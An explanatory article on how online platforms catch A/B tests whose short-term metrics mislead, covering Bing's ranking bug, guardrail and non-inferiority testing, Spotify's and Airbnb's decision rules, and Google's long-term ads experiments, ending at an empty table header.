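# How online platforms check whether a short-term metric misleads: guardrail metrics, long-term holdouts, surrogate indices and satisfaction surveys

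## Why a winning experiment can be a bad change

Before releasing a change to everyone, large online platforms such as search engines, social networks and streaming services usually run an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the changed product (the treatment) and others keep the existing one (the control). Most of these tests last days or weeks, so companies have to judge a change by what they can measure in that time, such as clicks, searches or revenue. The results they want usually take longer to appear, such as whether people still use the service in six months. A change can improve the short-term metrics while harming these long-term results. Companies check for this with guardrail metrics, long-running experiments, holdout groups, surrogate indices and satisfaction surveys.

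### Bing's ranking bug

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had two similar measures as their top long-term goals, revenue per search and query share (Bing's share of all search engine queries in a month), and many projects had incentives to raise them.

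Both figures rose because the results were bad. People who did not find their answer had to search again, which added to the query count. The ads also looked more relevant next to the degraded results, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues make the problem with the query count visible by splitting it into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

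A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. More sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people come back more often. More queries per session is usually a bad sign, since it tends to mean that people need more attempts to finish the same task (though a fall can also mean that they gave up). In an invented example, a person who has ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each makes 20 queries. Worse results raise this to 2.2 queries per session, for a total of 22, which is the 10% gain. If the same person then gets fed up and has only nine sessions, the total falls to 19.8, and Bing gets fewer queries than it did before the bug.

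Kohavi and colleagues do not report such a loss of visits for this bug, but infer it by comparison with a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to its competitors. The inference is reasonable, and a measurement elsewhere in the paper supports it. After another test in which a bug gave people a really bad experience, the affected groups had not fully recovered three months later. The paper leaves open whether this was the same bug.

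A large jump in revenue is not always a bad sign, however. In the book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes a Bing test of a new layout for ad titles that set off an alert for suspiciously high revenue within hours. The gain was real. Revenue rose 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no significant harm to the key measures of user experience. Judged on revenue alone, the ranking bug looks better than the new layout.

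### How an A/B test reaches a verdict

*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) describes how large technology companies usually decide whether to launch a change. A team builds the change, then runs an experiment on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks. If the results look promising, the team takes them to a launch review, which decides whether all users get the change.

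Random assignment makes the comparison informative because holidays, news events and competitors' moves then affect both groups alike. A consistent difference between the groups must come from the change itself or from chance, which the rest of the statistical analysis deals with.

Suppose a service puts 100,000 users in each group and counts how many return in the second week. In the control group 80.0% return, and in the treatment group 80.5% do. The treatment effect is the difference that the change causes in a metric, and the estimate here is 0.5 percentage points. A different random draw of users would have given a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures how much estimates typically vary between draws, and here it is roughly √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100,000), or 0.18 points. The estimate is therefore about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That makes it statistically significant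 by the usual convention, which requires more than 1.96 standard errors because a change with no effect would produce a gap that large in only 5% of tests.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of users that each group needs for 80% power:

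n = (z + 0.84)² × 2 × variance / effect²

Here z is the significance threshold (1.96 in the example), 0.84 is the term that sets the power to 80%, and the variance measures how much individual users differ (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a yes-or-no outcome that 80% of people reach). An effect of 0.5 percentage points requires about 100,000 users per group, and even a test this large would miss a real effect of that size one time in five. An effect of 0.1 points is five times smaller, so it requires 25 times as many users, or 2.5 million per group. With only 100,000 per group, the test would detect this smaller effect less than 9% of the time.

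Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, call the misuse of tests, confidence intervals and power "rampant". For example, the chance that a winning change is useless can be much higher than the 5% significance threshold, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests in which one idea in ten works and the others do nothing. At 80% power, it finds 80 of the 100 good ideas. About 22 of the 900 useless ones also come out as significant improvements (2.5%, since half of the false alarms point downwards), so more than a fifth of the winners are worthless. A success rate of one in ten is plausible. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) cite a figure of about 10% for the share of Google's roughly 12,000 experiments in 2009 that led to business changes, and at Microsoft about a third of tested ideas improved the metrics they were meant to improve.

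Larger samples and repeat tests reduce this kind of error, but they would not have helped with Bing's bug. A bigger test would only have measured the extra queries more precisely.

### Quick metrics and slow goals

A north-star metric is the long-term outcome that a company says it wants to improve, such as six-month retention, the share of users who are still there after six months. A proxy metric is a stand-in that the company can measure quickly. The overall evaluation criterion is the single measure the company uses to judge an experiment, and it often combines several metrics with different weights. At Bing, sessions per user became a key part of this criterion. Proxy divergence occurs when a change improves the proxy metric but fails to improve the real goal or makes it worse.

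Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Nobody at Bing set out to game the query count, but a company that tests thousands of changes and launches the winners will select whatever raises the metric, whether or not it improves the product. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if queries and revenue in a test really reflected Bing's long-term goals, Microsoft should have degraded its search results on purpose to raise them.

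Judging experiments by the north star itself is difficult because it tends to respond weakly to any single change. Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The metrics that most often showed a significant effect tended to be the least correlated with the long-term north star. The north star's own short-term value was the most correlated and the least sensitive.

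### Why companies do not simply wait

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which came out of an industry workshop, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. For comparison, *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019) reports that thirteen organisations, including Google, Amazon and Facebook, together tested a little over 100,000 treatments in a single year in the late 2010s. Most tests last two weeks or less, according to a 2019 finding cited in the 2026 paper. They range from about three days to three months, and travel sites need longer tests than social networks because people book trips less often than they use social networks.

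A platform that runs that many tests cannot measure a six-month outcome for each one. A team that runs two-week tests back to back completes thirteen in half a year, but would complete only one if it waited six months for the result. The tests would also have to be larger. Chou notes that the vast majority of changes to a subscription service have effects on retention that only very large experiments can detect, and large experiments leave fewer users for other tests. If every test needed 2.5 million users per group, as in the example above, a platform with 10 million users could run two six-month tests at a time without overlap, or four a year. Platforms do put the same user in several tests at once, but this does not raise the number of tests from four to 10,000.

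For many metrics, a longer test can detect smaller effects because new users keep arriving. Kohavi and colleagues found that this was not true of sessions per user, the metric Bing most wanted to raise. The uncertainty of a percentage effect rises with the standard deviation divided by the mean, and falls with the square root of the number of users. Over 31 days the number of users grew, but differences between heavy and light users made the standard deviation grow faster than the mean. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the width of the confidence interval barely changed. To detect a smaller effect, Bing had to put more users into the test each day, which brings back the problem of traffic.

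### Three ways a short test misleads

Apart from chance, a short test can mislead in three ways that adding more users will not fix: the effect may change over time, the harm may fall on something the company does not measure, or it may fall on people outside the comparison.

Effects change over time as users' behaviour changes. People may click on a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest (a novelty effect), or struggle with a new menu until they learn it (a primacy effect). When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its MSN home page open in a new window, the early response overstated the gain, but the lasting effect was still positive and the feature stayed. A sign reversal, where the short-term and long-term effects have opposite signs, is more serious. Bing's bug would be an example if the lost visits eventually outweighed the extra queries. Teams should be careful about reading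 such patterns into the first few days of data. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that, for a change with no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that contains 95% of estimates after three weeks. As data accumulate, the estimate drifts back towards zero, and hopeful teams mistake this drift for a real trend.

A change can do harm from the first day without the team noticing, because they aren't measuring what it harms. In another of the paper's examples, engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code slowed users down slightly, yet recorded clicks went up, even though users weren't clicking more. Websites commonly log a click through a small message from the browser, and several browsers cancel that message when the user moves to the next page. The delay gave more of the messages time to arrive. A team that looked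 only at clicks would have launched a slower product and counted it as an improvement. Speed is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell from a log whether people found the right answer or regret the evening they spent on the site.

The remaining problem is that an A/B test estimates only the difference between two groups, so whatever affects both equally disappears from the result. If a change leads users in the treatment group to post things that annoy users in both groups, and satisfaction drops by two points in each, the estimated effect on satisfaction is zero. The test also leaves out people who do not use the product. It cannot show whether a change would attract new users or put them off, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. For this reason, Kohavi and colleagues exclude users per month, the first factor in Bing's query count, from the criterion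 for experiments.

The checks address different parts of this:

- For harm outside the target metric, companies set guardrail metrics, which a change is not meant to improve but must not harm beyond a set limit; a counter-metric is a guardrail that they choose because gaming the target would make it worse.
- For effects that grow, fade or reverse, they run long-running experiments, which are A/B tests of one change that continue for months or years.
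- For harm that builds up over many launches, each of which looked fine in its own test, they keep a holdout, a random group of users who do not get a set of launched changes.
- For decisions that cannot wait for the long-term outcome, they use a surrogate index, a prediction of that outcome from several short-term ones.
- For experiences that clicks and minutes do not reveal, they ask users directly in satisfaction surveys.

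All five still usually rely on comparing one group of users with another, so they can all miss a harm that both groups share or that affects people in neither group.

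## Guardrail metrics and counter-metrics

Airbnb's technology blog, as quoted in Mixpanel's *Guardrail metrics*, gives a hypothetical example in which leaving hosts' house rules off the checkout page raises bookings but lowers ratings. Presumably some guests would book a place whose rules don't suit them and find out on arrival. Airbnb does not report a test of this. If it happened, the checkout team would record a success, and the lower ratings would appear in a metric that a different team watches.

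If the company makes ratings a guardrail metric, the checkout team's own test must measure them too. If the result breaks a limit set in advance, the company either blocks the launch or has reviewers decide whether the gain is worth the loss.

### Choosing the metrics and the limit

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a paper on misread experiments at Microsoft, gives page load time as an example of a guardrail. Page load time and the share of users who experience a crash are both performance guardrails. Business guardrails track revenue or subscriptions in tests that aim to improve something else. User-experience guardrails track signs that people are having a worse experience, and Spotify lists uninstalls and contacts with customer support among them.

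These kinds of guardrails suit almost any test, so a company can require them. At Spotify, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in 2025. The company sets the required guardrails for the whole screen so that teams can't leave one out by accident.

To choose a counter-metric, a team works out how it could raise the target metric without improving the product, then measures what would get worse. If removing house rules raises bookings, the counter-metric is ratings. For Bing's query count, it is sessions per user. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a test of a change meant to increase the minutes of music people play. The test uses podcast minutes as a guardrail because the change could increase music listening by drawing people away from podcasts. Page load time would not reveal any of these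 problems.

The choice of guardrails also determines whose interests they protect, and a revenue guardrail can block a change that makes users safer.

Requiring that a guardrail metric not worsen at all is rarely practical. Dmitriev and colleagues note that a new feature usually slows a page slightly, if only because it adds code. Companies therefore set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest deterioration they will accept. The margin depends on how much the loss matters to the company, so it cannot be calculated from statistics. For a service with 10 million users, a margin of 0.3 percentage points on retention means accepting the loss of up to 30,000 users to launch one feature. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters often find the margin hard to choose.

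### "No significant harm" and non-inferiority

The easiest way to check a guardrail is to look for a statistically significant decline and launch if there is none. *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that most experimentation platforms still use a version of this rule for changes that should not affect the metrics, such as software migrations. They treat such a change as safe if the confidence interval (the estimated effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contains zero.

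A small test has a wide confidence interval, which can contain zero even if the change does real harm. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an MSN test that showed a 0.5% rise in page views per user, which was not statistically significant. A 0.5% change matters to a business of that size, but the interval extended about 5% in each direction, and the test had 80% power only for changes of 7.8% or more. The team could not have learned from it whether page views had risen slightly, fallen slightly or stayed the same.

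A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the harm is at least as large as the margin, and the change passes only if the data rule this out. The two rules are:

- no significant harm: launch unless estimate + 1.96 × standard error < 0
- non-inferiority: launch only if estimate − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

The second rule uses 1.645 because the test is one-sided at the 5% level. A change whose true harm equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing.

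Suppose that 60% of users return and the margin is 0.3 percentage points. The sample-size formula from the previous section applies, with the margin in place of the effect:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × (0.6 × 0.4) / 0.003² ≈ 330,000 users per group

A change that has no effect on retention passes a test of this size 80% of the time. Halving the margin to 0.15 points would require 1.3 million users per group. If the change instead lowers retention by 0.1 points, only 0.2 points separate it from the original 0.3-point margin, and the team needs about 740,000 users per group for the same chance of passing.

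The table compares the two rules in this example.

| Users per group | True change in retention | Chance of passing "no significant harm" | Chance of passing non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | none | 97.5% | 15% |
| 20,000 | −0.5 points | 83% | 2% |
| 330,000 | none | 97.5% | 80% |
| 330,000 | −0.5 points | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 million | −0.1 points | 10% | over 99.9% |

With 20,000 users per group, a change that does serious damage passes the first rule 83% of the time, so a team that wants to launch has a reason to keep its test small. With 5 million users per group, the same rule usually blocks a change whose loss is only a third of what the company said it would accept. Non-inferiority testing avoids both errors, but in a small test it also blocks most harmless changes.

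According to Alcain and colleagues, practitioners frequently abandon non-inferiority tests because they cannot get enough users, and go back to checking whether the interval contains zero. Schultzberg and colleagues describe a related habit, in which experimenters leave a metric off the list of guardrails because including it would require too large a test. If they still look at the metric before deciding whether to launch, it influences the decision but they no longer control the error rate.

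### Putting a price on the risk

Alcain and colleagues propose a compromise that works at any sample size. They calculate the expected loss from launching, which is the probability that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does. For an estimate m with standard error s, and no prior information about the effect, this is:

expected loss = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. If two tests of the retention example both estimate an effect of exactly zero, each leaves a 50% probability of harm. The expected loss is 0.20 points (0.33% of the 60% baseline) with 20,000 users per group and 0.05 points (0.08%) with 330,000, so noise now counts against the change.

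The paper sets a threshold of 0.3% for sending a change to review and 1% for blocking it. By those limits, the small test would go to review and the large one would launch. The evidence for these thresholds is thin. Alcain and colleagues compared them with an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, 14 launched and three blocked. They matched all 17 decisions after tuning the threshold to these cases. When they instead tested each case against a threshold set using only the others, they missed one of the three blocked changes. A simpler rule based only on the probability of harm did equally well, because the 17 tests had similar precision. Agreement with the committee also does not show that the 14 launches were harmless.

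Another approach removes the fixed limit. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) gives each metric a weight, adds up the weighted effects and compares the expected result of launching with that of rolling back. To turn a metric into a guardrail, the company gives it a very large weight. This makes the trade-off explicit but sets no hard floor. If a 1% fall in ratings counts 50 times as much as a 1% rise in bookings, the method still favors launching a change that lowers ratings by 0.1% if it raises bookings by more than 5%. This is a defect only if the company wants the guardrail to block such a fall regardless of gains in other metrics.

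### Many guardrails in one test

According to Dmitriev and colleagues, most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to launch. Adding guardrails creates a different problem under each testing rule.

If a team looks for statistically significant harm, every extra guardrail adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent guardrails, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless change sets off at least one alarm in 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of experiments. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of guardrails, which gives each one a level of 0.25%. This brings the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5% but makes real harm harder to detect. In the retention example with 330,000 users per group, the chance of detecting a true loss of 0.3 points falls from 80% to 37%.

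If a team requires proof of non-inferiority on every guardrail, a false alarm is a harmless change that fails at least one of them. When each test is planned for 80% power, a harmless change passes five independent guardrails only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, and ten only 11% of the time. With five guardrails, the team would discard two thirds of its harmless changes.

Real metrics tend to be correlated, which makes both problems milder. In simulations by Schultzberg and colleagues, five almost perfectly correlated guardrails all passed 77% of the time, compared with 33% for five independent ones.

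### Spotify's decision rule

Spotify has written its answer into the software that analyses its experiments. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* explains that the company built the first version in early 2020, after studying how its experimenters used metrics in practice. The software recommends a launch if and only if:

1. at least one success metric improves significantly;
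2. every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test;
3. no success, guardrail or additional "deterioration" metric gets significantly worse;
4. no quality test finds a fault in the experiment itself.

Spotify monitors deterioration metrics for significant declines without setting a margin. The quality tests include a check for sample ratio mismatch, where the groups differ in size by more than chance would explain. If a company assigns users equally and the treatment group ends up noticeably smaller, something has probably removed users from it, and the comparison is no longer fair.

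The rule requires only one success metric to improve, so testing several gives a useless change several chances to look good. A company that accepts a false-positive rate of α therefore tests each of its S success metrics at α/S. The guardrails don't need this correction, because all of them have to pass and adding more cannot make it easier for a harmful change to get through.

The guardrails need more power. Let β be the accepted chance of rejecting a good change, usually 20%, and G the number of guardrails. The rule requires success on each guardrail and on the group of success metrics, which makes G + 1 requirements. Spotify divides β equally among them and plans every success and guardrail test for a power of 1 − β/(G + 1). With five guardrails, that is 1 − 0.2/6, or 96.7%. The retention guardrail from the example then needs about 645,000 users per group instead of 330,000.

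Deterioration and quality tests can also block a good change by mistake. Spotify sets a total false-alarm rate for them, α₋, and divides it equally among all these tests. The chance of failure that remains for each success or guardrail test is:

β* = (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋) × (G + 1))

With α₋ at 1%, this lowers β* only from 3.3% to 3.2%, which Spotify considers negligible. The formula doesn't work if α₋ exceeds β, because false alarms alone would then reject good changes more often than β allows, however many users the test included.

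Schultzberg and colleagues checked the corrections in simulations with five success metrics that truly improved and five guardrails that did not change, where all ten metrics were independent. Without any correction, the rule recommended only 26% of these good changes. Correcting the false-positive rates alone raised this to 32%, and the full correction raised it to 86%. This exceeds the 80% target because the formula is built for the worst case, and the rate reaches 95% when the metrics are almost perfectly correlated. Tests that use the method therefore include more users than they need to reach the target.

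The rule produces a recommendation, and Spotify acknowledges that it does not suit every case, such as when a decision depends on factors outside the experiment.

### Airbnb's system of escalation

Airbnb puts more of the decision in human hands. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes the system on the basis of an account by Tatiana Xifara, a data scientist at the company. It applies three rules:

- Impact: the estimated fall in a metric must not exceed a threshold t.
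- Power: the standard error must be below a set fraction of t, for example 0.8t.
- Significant harm: for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant decline triggers a review, however small it is.

A change that fails a rule goes to the affected teams and other stakeholders for further analysis. They eventually approve most of these changes.

The power rule keeps a test from passing just because it is small, but its standard-error limit of 0.8t is far less strict than a non-inferiority test. Suppose t is 0.5%, which equals 0.3 points on a retention rate of 60%. The rule then allows a standard error of up to 0.24 points, which takes about 83,000 users per group, a quarter of what the non-inferiority test needed. At that precision, the impact rule flags 11% of changes that do no harm. It also misses half of the changes whose true loss equals t and 11% of those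 whose loss is twice as large. Review can correct the false alarms, but nobody reviews a missed change unless the third rule flags it.

Airbnb also scales t to an experiment's coverage, the share of all users it includes. A test with low coverage collects data slowly, so a fixed threshold would make it run much longer. With a tenth of the users, the standard error is about three times as large, and raising t by the same factor would let the test finish on time. This makes sense if the change will only reach that tenth of users, because a 1.6% loss among them is a loss of 0.16% overall. But if the company plans to give the change to everyone after a small test, the looser threshold allows a larger loss on weaker evidence.

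Waiting for a review would take too long when a change breaks something outright. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* (Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues) describes a separate system, Safe Deploys, which exposes users to a change in stages during its first 24 hours. It automatically shuts the experiment down if a metric falls by more than 20% with a p-value of 0.01 or less, adjusted for repeated looks at the data. A broken booking button would trigger a shutdown, but a 0.5% decline would not.

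Microsoft automatically shuts down experiments when a metric moves unexpectedly far in either direction, because a sudden gain can also result from a fault. In a Windows Store test described by Dmitriev and colleagues, views of one type of page rose by 10% because the pages displayed no content and people kept trying to open them.

### Wide margins and small losses

A team that chooses its own margin can make a guardrail almost meaningless by setting the margin too wide. If the retention margin were 2 points instead of 0.3, a 1-point loss would almost always pass a non-inferiority test with 330,000 users per group. Partly for this reason, Spotify also checks guardrail metrics for significant deterioration, which would catch the loss in a test of that size. But with a 2-point margin, a team can justify a test with only about 7,400 users per group. At that size, a 1-point loss passes the non-inferiority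 test a third of the time, and the deterioration test adds no protection because any result that passes the non-inferiority test also passes it.

Even a sensible margin limits only the harm from a single launch, so small losses can add up across launches. Suppose a company tests 40 changes, each of which lowers retention by 0.1 points, a third of the margin. With 330,000 users per group, each change has about an even chance of passing. About 20 would launch, and if their effects add up, retention would fall from 60% to 58% even though no single change exceeded the margin. Larger tests would increase the total loss, because with 5 million users per group nearly all 40 changes would pass and retention would fall by about 4 points.

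A company could limit the total retention loss it accepts in a year and divide that limit among its launches. With a limit of 1 point and 50 launches, each launch would get a margin of 0.02 points, and proving non-inferiority would take about 74 million users per group. As a forecast, it is too pessimistic to assume that every launch will lose its full margin, since many launches improve retention or have no effect on it. But few companies could run even one test of that size, so they have to measure the accumulated effect another way, such as with a holdout.

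Testing many variants adds to the losses. A change whose true harm equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing one non-inferiority test, but if a team tests ten such variants, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Alcain and colleagues call this the "Safe" Winner's Curse and warn that it can erode metrics over time. They suggest, as future work, pulling noisy estimates towards the average effect of past launches. They do not measure how much metrics have eroded at Meta.

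The problem becomes more pressing as experiments become easier to run. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system of AI agents at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou that proposes changes to recommendations, writes the code and runs the A/B tests. Guardrails can block a change that wins its test. In three weeks the system turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready to launch. Checking each change separately does not limit the combined harm from the changes that pass.

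### Ratios with a moving denominator

Many guardrails are ratios, such as clicks per display or seconds per page load, and a ratio can fall because its denominator grew. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test in which MSN moved a module of links higher up its home page. Clicks on the module rose by 74%, but displays rose by 200% because people no longer had to scroll as far to see it. The share of displays that led to a click therefore fell by 40%, which would trigger almost any guardrail. Clicks on the page as a whole held steady and revenue went up, so the team judged the change a success.

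The set of events that an average covers can change too. In another MSN test, the treatment made links on the home page open in a new browser tab, and the home page's average load time rose by 8.3%, although no page had become slower. Users in the control group returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. In the treatment group, the home page stayed open in its old tab, so the average no longer included these fast reloads, and the number of page loads fell by 7.8%.

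Both cases are false alarms, but the same mechanism can hide harm. Suppose 90 out of 100 page loads take one second and the other ten, on slow connections, take eight, for an average of 1.7 seconds. A change then makes half of the people with slow connections give up before the page loads, so their visits are never logged. The average falls to 1.4 seconds, and the guardrail metric improves even though the site is no faster.

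Dmitriev and colleagues recommend reporting the numerator and denominator next to every ratio, and warning the team automatically when the two groups' denominators do not match. The team can then split the metric until it finds a part it can compare fairly. For the page with new tabs, that part was the load time of visits that did not use the back button.

### Outcomes slower than the test

A guardrail metric can also have enough users and a sensible margin and still move too late to catch a problem. MSN once replaced the Outlook.com button on its home page with one that opened the mail program on the user's computer. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%. Metrics related to retention and satisfaction did not change significantly, so a rule that blocks only significant harm would not have stopped the new button.

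The team grew suspicious because the gain was too large for such a small change, and daily clicks on the new button were dropping fast. Dmitriev and colleagues believe that confused users clicked the button again when it did not take them to the website, and may have tried the button next to it to see if it still worked. Microsoft ended the test early to spare users further annoyance. This explanation is an inference from the click data, but it fits the daily decline better than the idea that people liked the new button.

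Including more users in the test might not have made the retention metric more useful. A person annoyed by a button may keep visiting out of habit for weeks before switching to another site, and a two-week test counts that person as retained.

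## Running one experiment for months or years

If a confusing change drives someone away after two months, an A/B test records the loss only if it is still running, so the most direct way to check a short test is to extend it. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single change for three months or more, and Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically take four months. Longer tests allow slow effects to appear, but they also allow more time for seasonal changes, other product updates and users changing browsers to distort the comparison.

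### Why effects change over time

Some effects change over time because users change their behaviour. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) use the term "user-learning" for the changes in behaviour that cause novelty and primacy effects. Fatigue resembles a novelty effect but sets in more slowly. For example, a person may open most of an app's notifications in the first week and ignore nearly all of them by the third month.

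An effect can also disappear because people only bought earlier than they otherwise would have. Suppose an online shop offers the treatment group a one-week discount, and that group's sales rise from 100 to 130 while the control group pays full price and stays at 100 a week. If customers were stocking up, the treatment group's sales might drop to 90 in each of the next three weeks. Both groups would then total 400 over the four weeks, although a one-week test would have shown a 30% gain.

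Pricing tests at Airbnb have a related problem, because guests book some nights months ahead and others at the last minute. A lower price may bring in early bookings for nights that would later have sold for more. Sigerson and colleagues list pricing tests with this bias among the cases where short-run and long-run effects can have opposite signs.

People often leave a service some time after they decide to. A subscriber who loses interest on the third day of a monthly plan still counts as a subscriber until the plan comes up for renewal. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the month, fewer than half of subscribers will reach one during a two-week test. Recommendation systems can also run out of good material, so a change that shows people the best videos sooner may leave weaker ones for later.

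Many of these processes make an effect grow. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). YouTube tested more varied recommendations for over four months, and the increase in daily viewers grew over time.

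Participants in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper said that the effect of a social media ranking change on daily active users (the people who use the service on a given day) can take roughly a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, it reaches only 28% of its final size after two weeks and 88% after three months.

### Google's search ads: separating learning from the change itself

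In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google's Search Ads group studied how the ads that people have seen on Google's search pages affect their willingness to click on later ones. They call a fall in that willingness ads blindness and a rise ads sightedness. They also explain their method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

An invented example shows why a long A/B test was not enough. Google adds a fourth ad to the page for the treatment group, and the share of searches that lead to an ad click rises from 6.0% to 7.2%. In the third month the share is 7.0% in the treatment group and still 6.0% in the control group, so the gain has shrunk from 1.2 points to 1.0. Users may have learned to ignore ads, or perhaps fewer advertisers had anything relevant to offer that month. The comparison contains both:

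gain in month three = immediate effect of the fourth ad in month three + effect of what users have learned

Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for changes in a treatment's immediate effect with a statistical model. Seasons and updates to other systems can change that effect, and nobody could predict which of them would interact with a given treatment. The learned effect is also small, so the estimate would have depended heavily on the model's assumptions.

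They changed the experiment instead by adding a post-period. After the groups have seen different ads for several months, both get the same ads. This removes the immediate effect, so any remaining difference, apart from chance, comes from what the groups saw earlier. If the former treatment group clicks on ads in 5.88% of searches and the control group in 6.0%, the extra ads have made people 2% less willing to click. Google also compares the groups under identical conditions before the test to check that they started out alike.

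The difference in the post-period is 0.12 points, a tenth of the original 1.2-point gain. By the sample-size formula, detecting it with the same power takes about 100 times as many users. It also can't be measured until the treatment has ended, when people are seeing ordinary ads again and may start to unlearn the habit, so a long post-period could understate the habit's effect.

Google adds another group to follow learning as it happens. Google identifies users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. In the ordinary treatment group, which Hohnhold and colleagues call the cookie experiment, the same cookies get the fourth ad for months. The added group is the cookie-day experiment. Each day, Google draws a new random set of cookies from a large pool that normally gets ordinary ads, and shows them the fourth ad for that day only.

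| Group | Ads today | Ads in the past months |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Three | Three |
| Cookie experiment | Four | Four |
| Cookie-day experiment | Four | Three on almost every day |

The cookie and cookie-day groups see the same page today but have different histories, so the gap between them measures learning. Google calls this the cookie-cookie-day comparison. The gap between the cookie-day and control groups measures the immediate effect, because those groups see different pages today but have nearly the same history.

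Suppose that in month three the cookie-day group clicks on ads in 7.15% of searches. The immediate effect is then 7.15 − 6.0 = 1.15 points, and the learning effect is 7.0 − 7.15 = −0.15 points. The gain shrank by 0.2 points, of which 0.15 came from users learning to ignore ads and 0.05 from something else, such as the season.

The method also works without cookies and outside search. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) used a similar design to study how many ads to place in LinkedIn's feed. They kept some groups of members fixed and reshuffled others at random.

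Google applied the cookie-cookie-day comparison to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. In each group, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they saw. One learning rate, β, fitted all ten curves reasonably well:

learned effect after t days = final effect × (1 − e^(−βt))

Google can use a curve like this to estimate the final effect before users have fully adjusted, but the estimate is uncertain if most of the adjustment has yet to happen. In Google's studies of ads on phones, the learned effects were still growing after many weeks.

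### Forecasting the learned effect

A three-month study of every proposed change would have slowed Google's work on ads, so Hohnhold and colleagues built models that predict learning from measures available in a short test. The main drivers were the relevance of the ads that people had seen or clicked and the quality of the landing pages (the pages the ads led to). A simple model of this kind has the form:

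predicted change in willingness to click = a × change in ad relevance + b × change in landing-page quality

The company estimates a and b from past long-term studies. It can then include the model's prediction in the overall evaluation criterion for short tests. Suppose a change raises revenue by 5% in two weeks, but the model predicts that users will become 6% less willing to click. If revenue is proportional to clicks, long-run revenue will be 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 times its original level, a loss of 1.3%.

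The models are based on few observations, because each one requires a study of about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that the usual check, hiding some of the data and predicting it from the rest, can greatly overstate a model's accuracy here. If two studies tested almost the same change and only one is hidden, the model is fitted to data that nearly matches the hidden result. Hohnhold and colleagues also left out changes to the page's design, whose effects they found much harder to model.

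Hohnhold and colleagues use the models to address a doubt about their measurements. Measuring slow learning requires cookies that last for months, and people who keep their cookies that long may be unusual. The researchers argue that errors caused by the cookies would be unlikely to track ad quality as closely as the measured effects do. They also found that stronger treatments had larger effects. This is good evidence that the learning is real, but people who often clear their cookies could still learn at a different rate.

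In 2011 Google changed the auction that selects and ranks search ads, giving more weight to people's satisfaction after they click. The studies helped motivate and evaluate this change, and they also led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business. They add that showing more ads does not bring in more money in the long run, though short-term tests might suggest that it does. If the cut did reduce revenue at first, its effect on revenue later became positive.

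The finding for mobile ads came after Google had widely launched the larger number of ads on phones, but in time to shape the reduction. A company judging only by short-run revenue might have rejected that reduction. Google returned to the question of how many ads to show in 2015, when it decided to test a fourth ad at the top of its results despite objections from some employees, according to The Star's *Google search upgrades make it harder for websites to win traffic* (2020).

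### Five other long experiments

Companies have published results from long experiments on different kinds of change. In some, the short test misjudged only the size of the effect, while in others it also got the direction wrong.

| Experiment | Early result | Later result | Sign or size | Before or after wide launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
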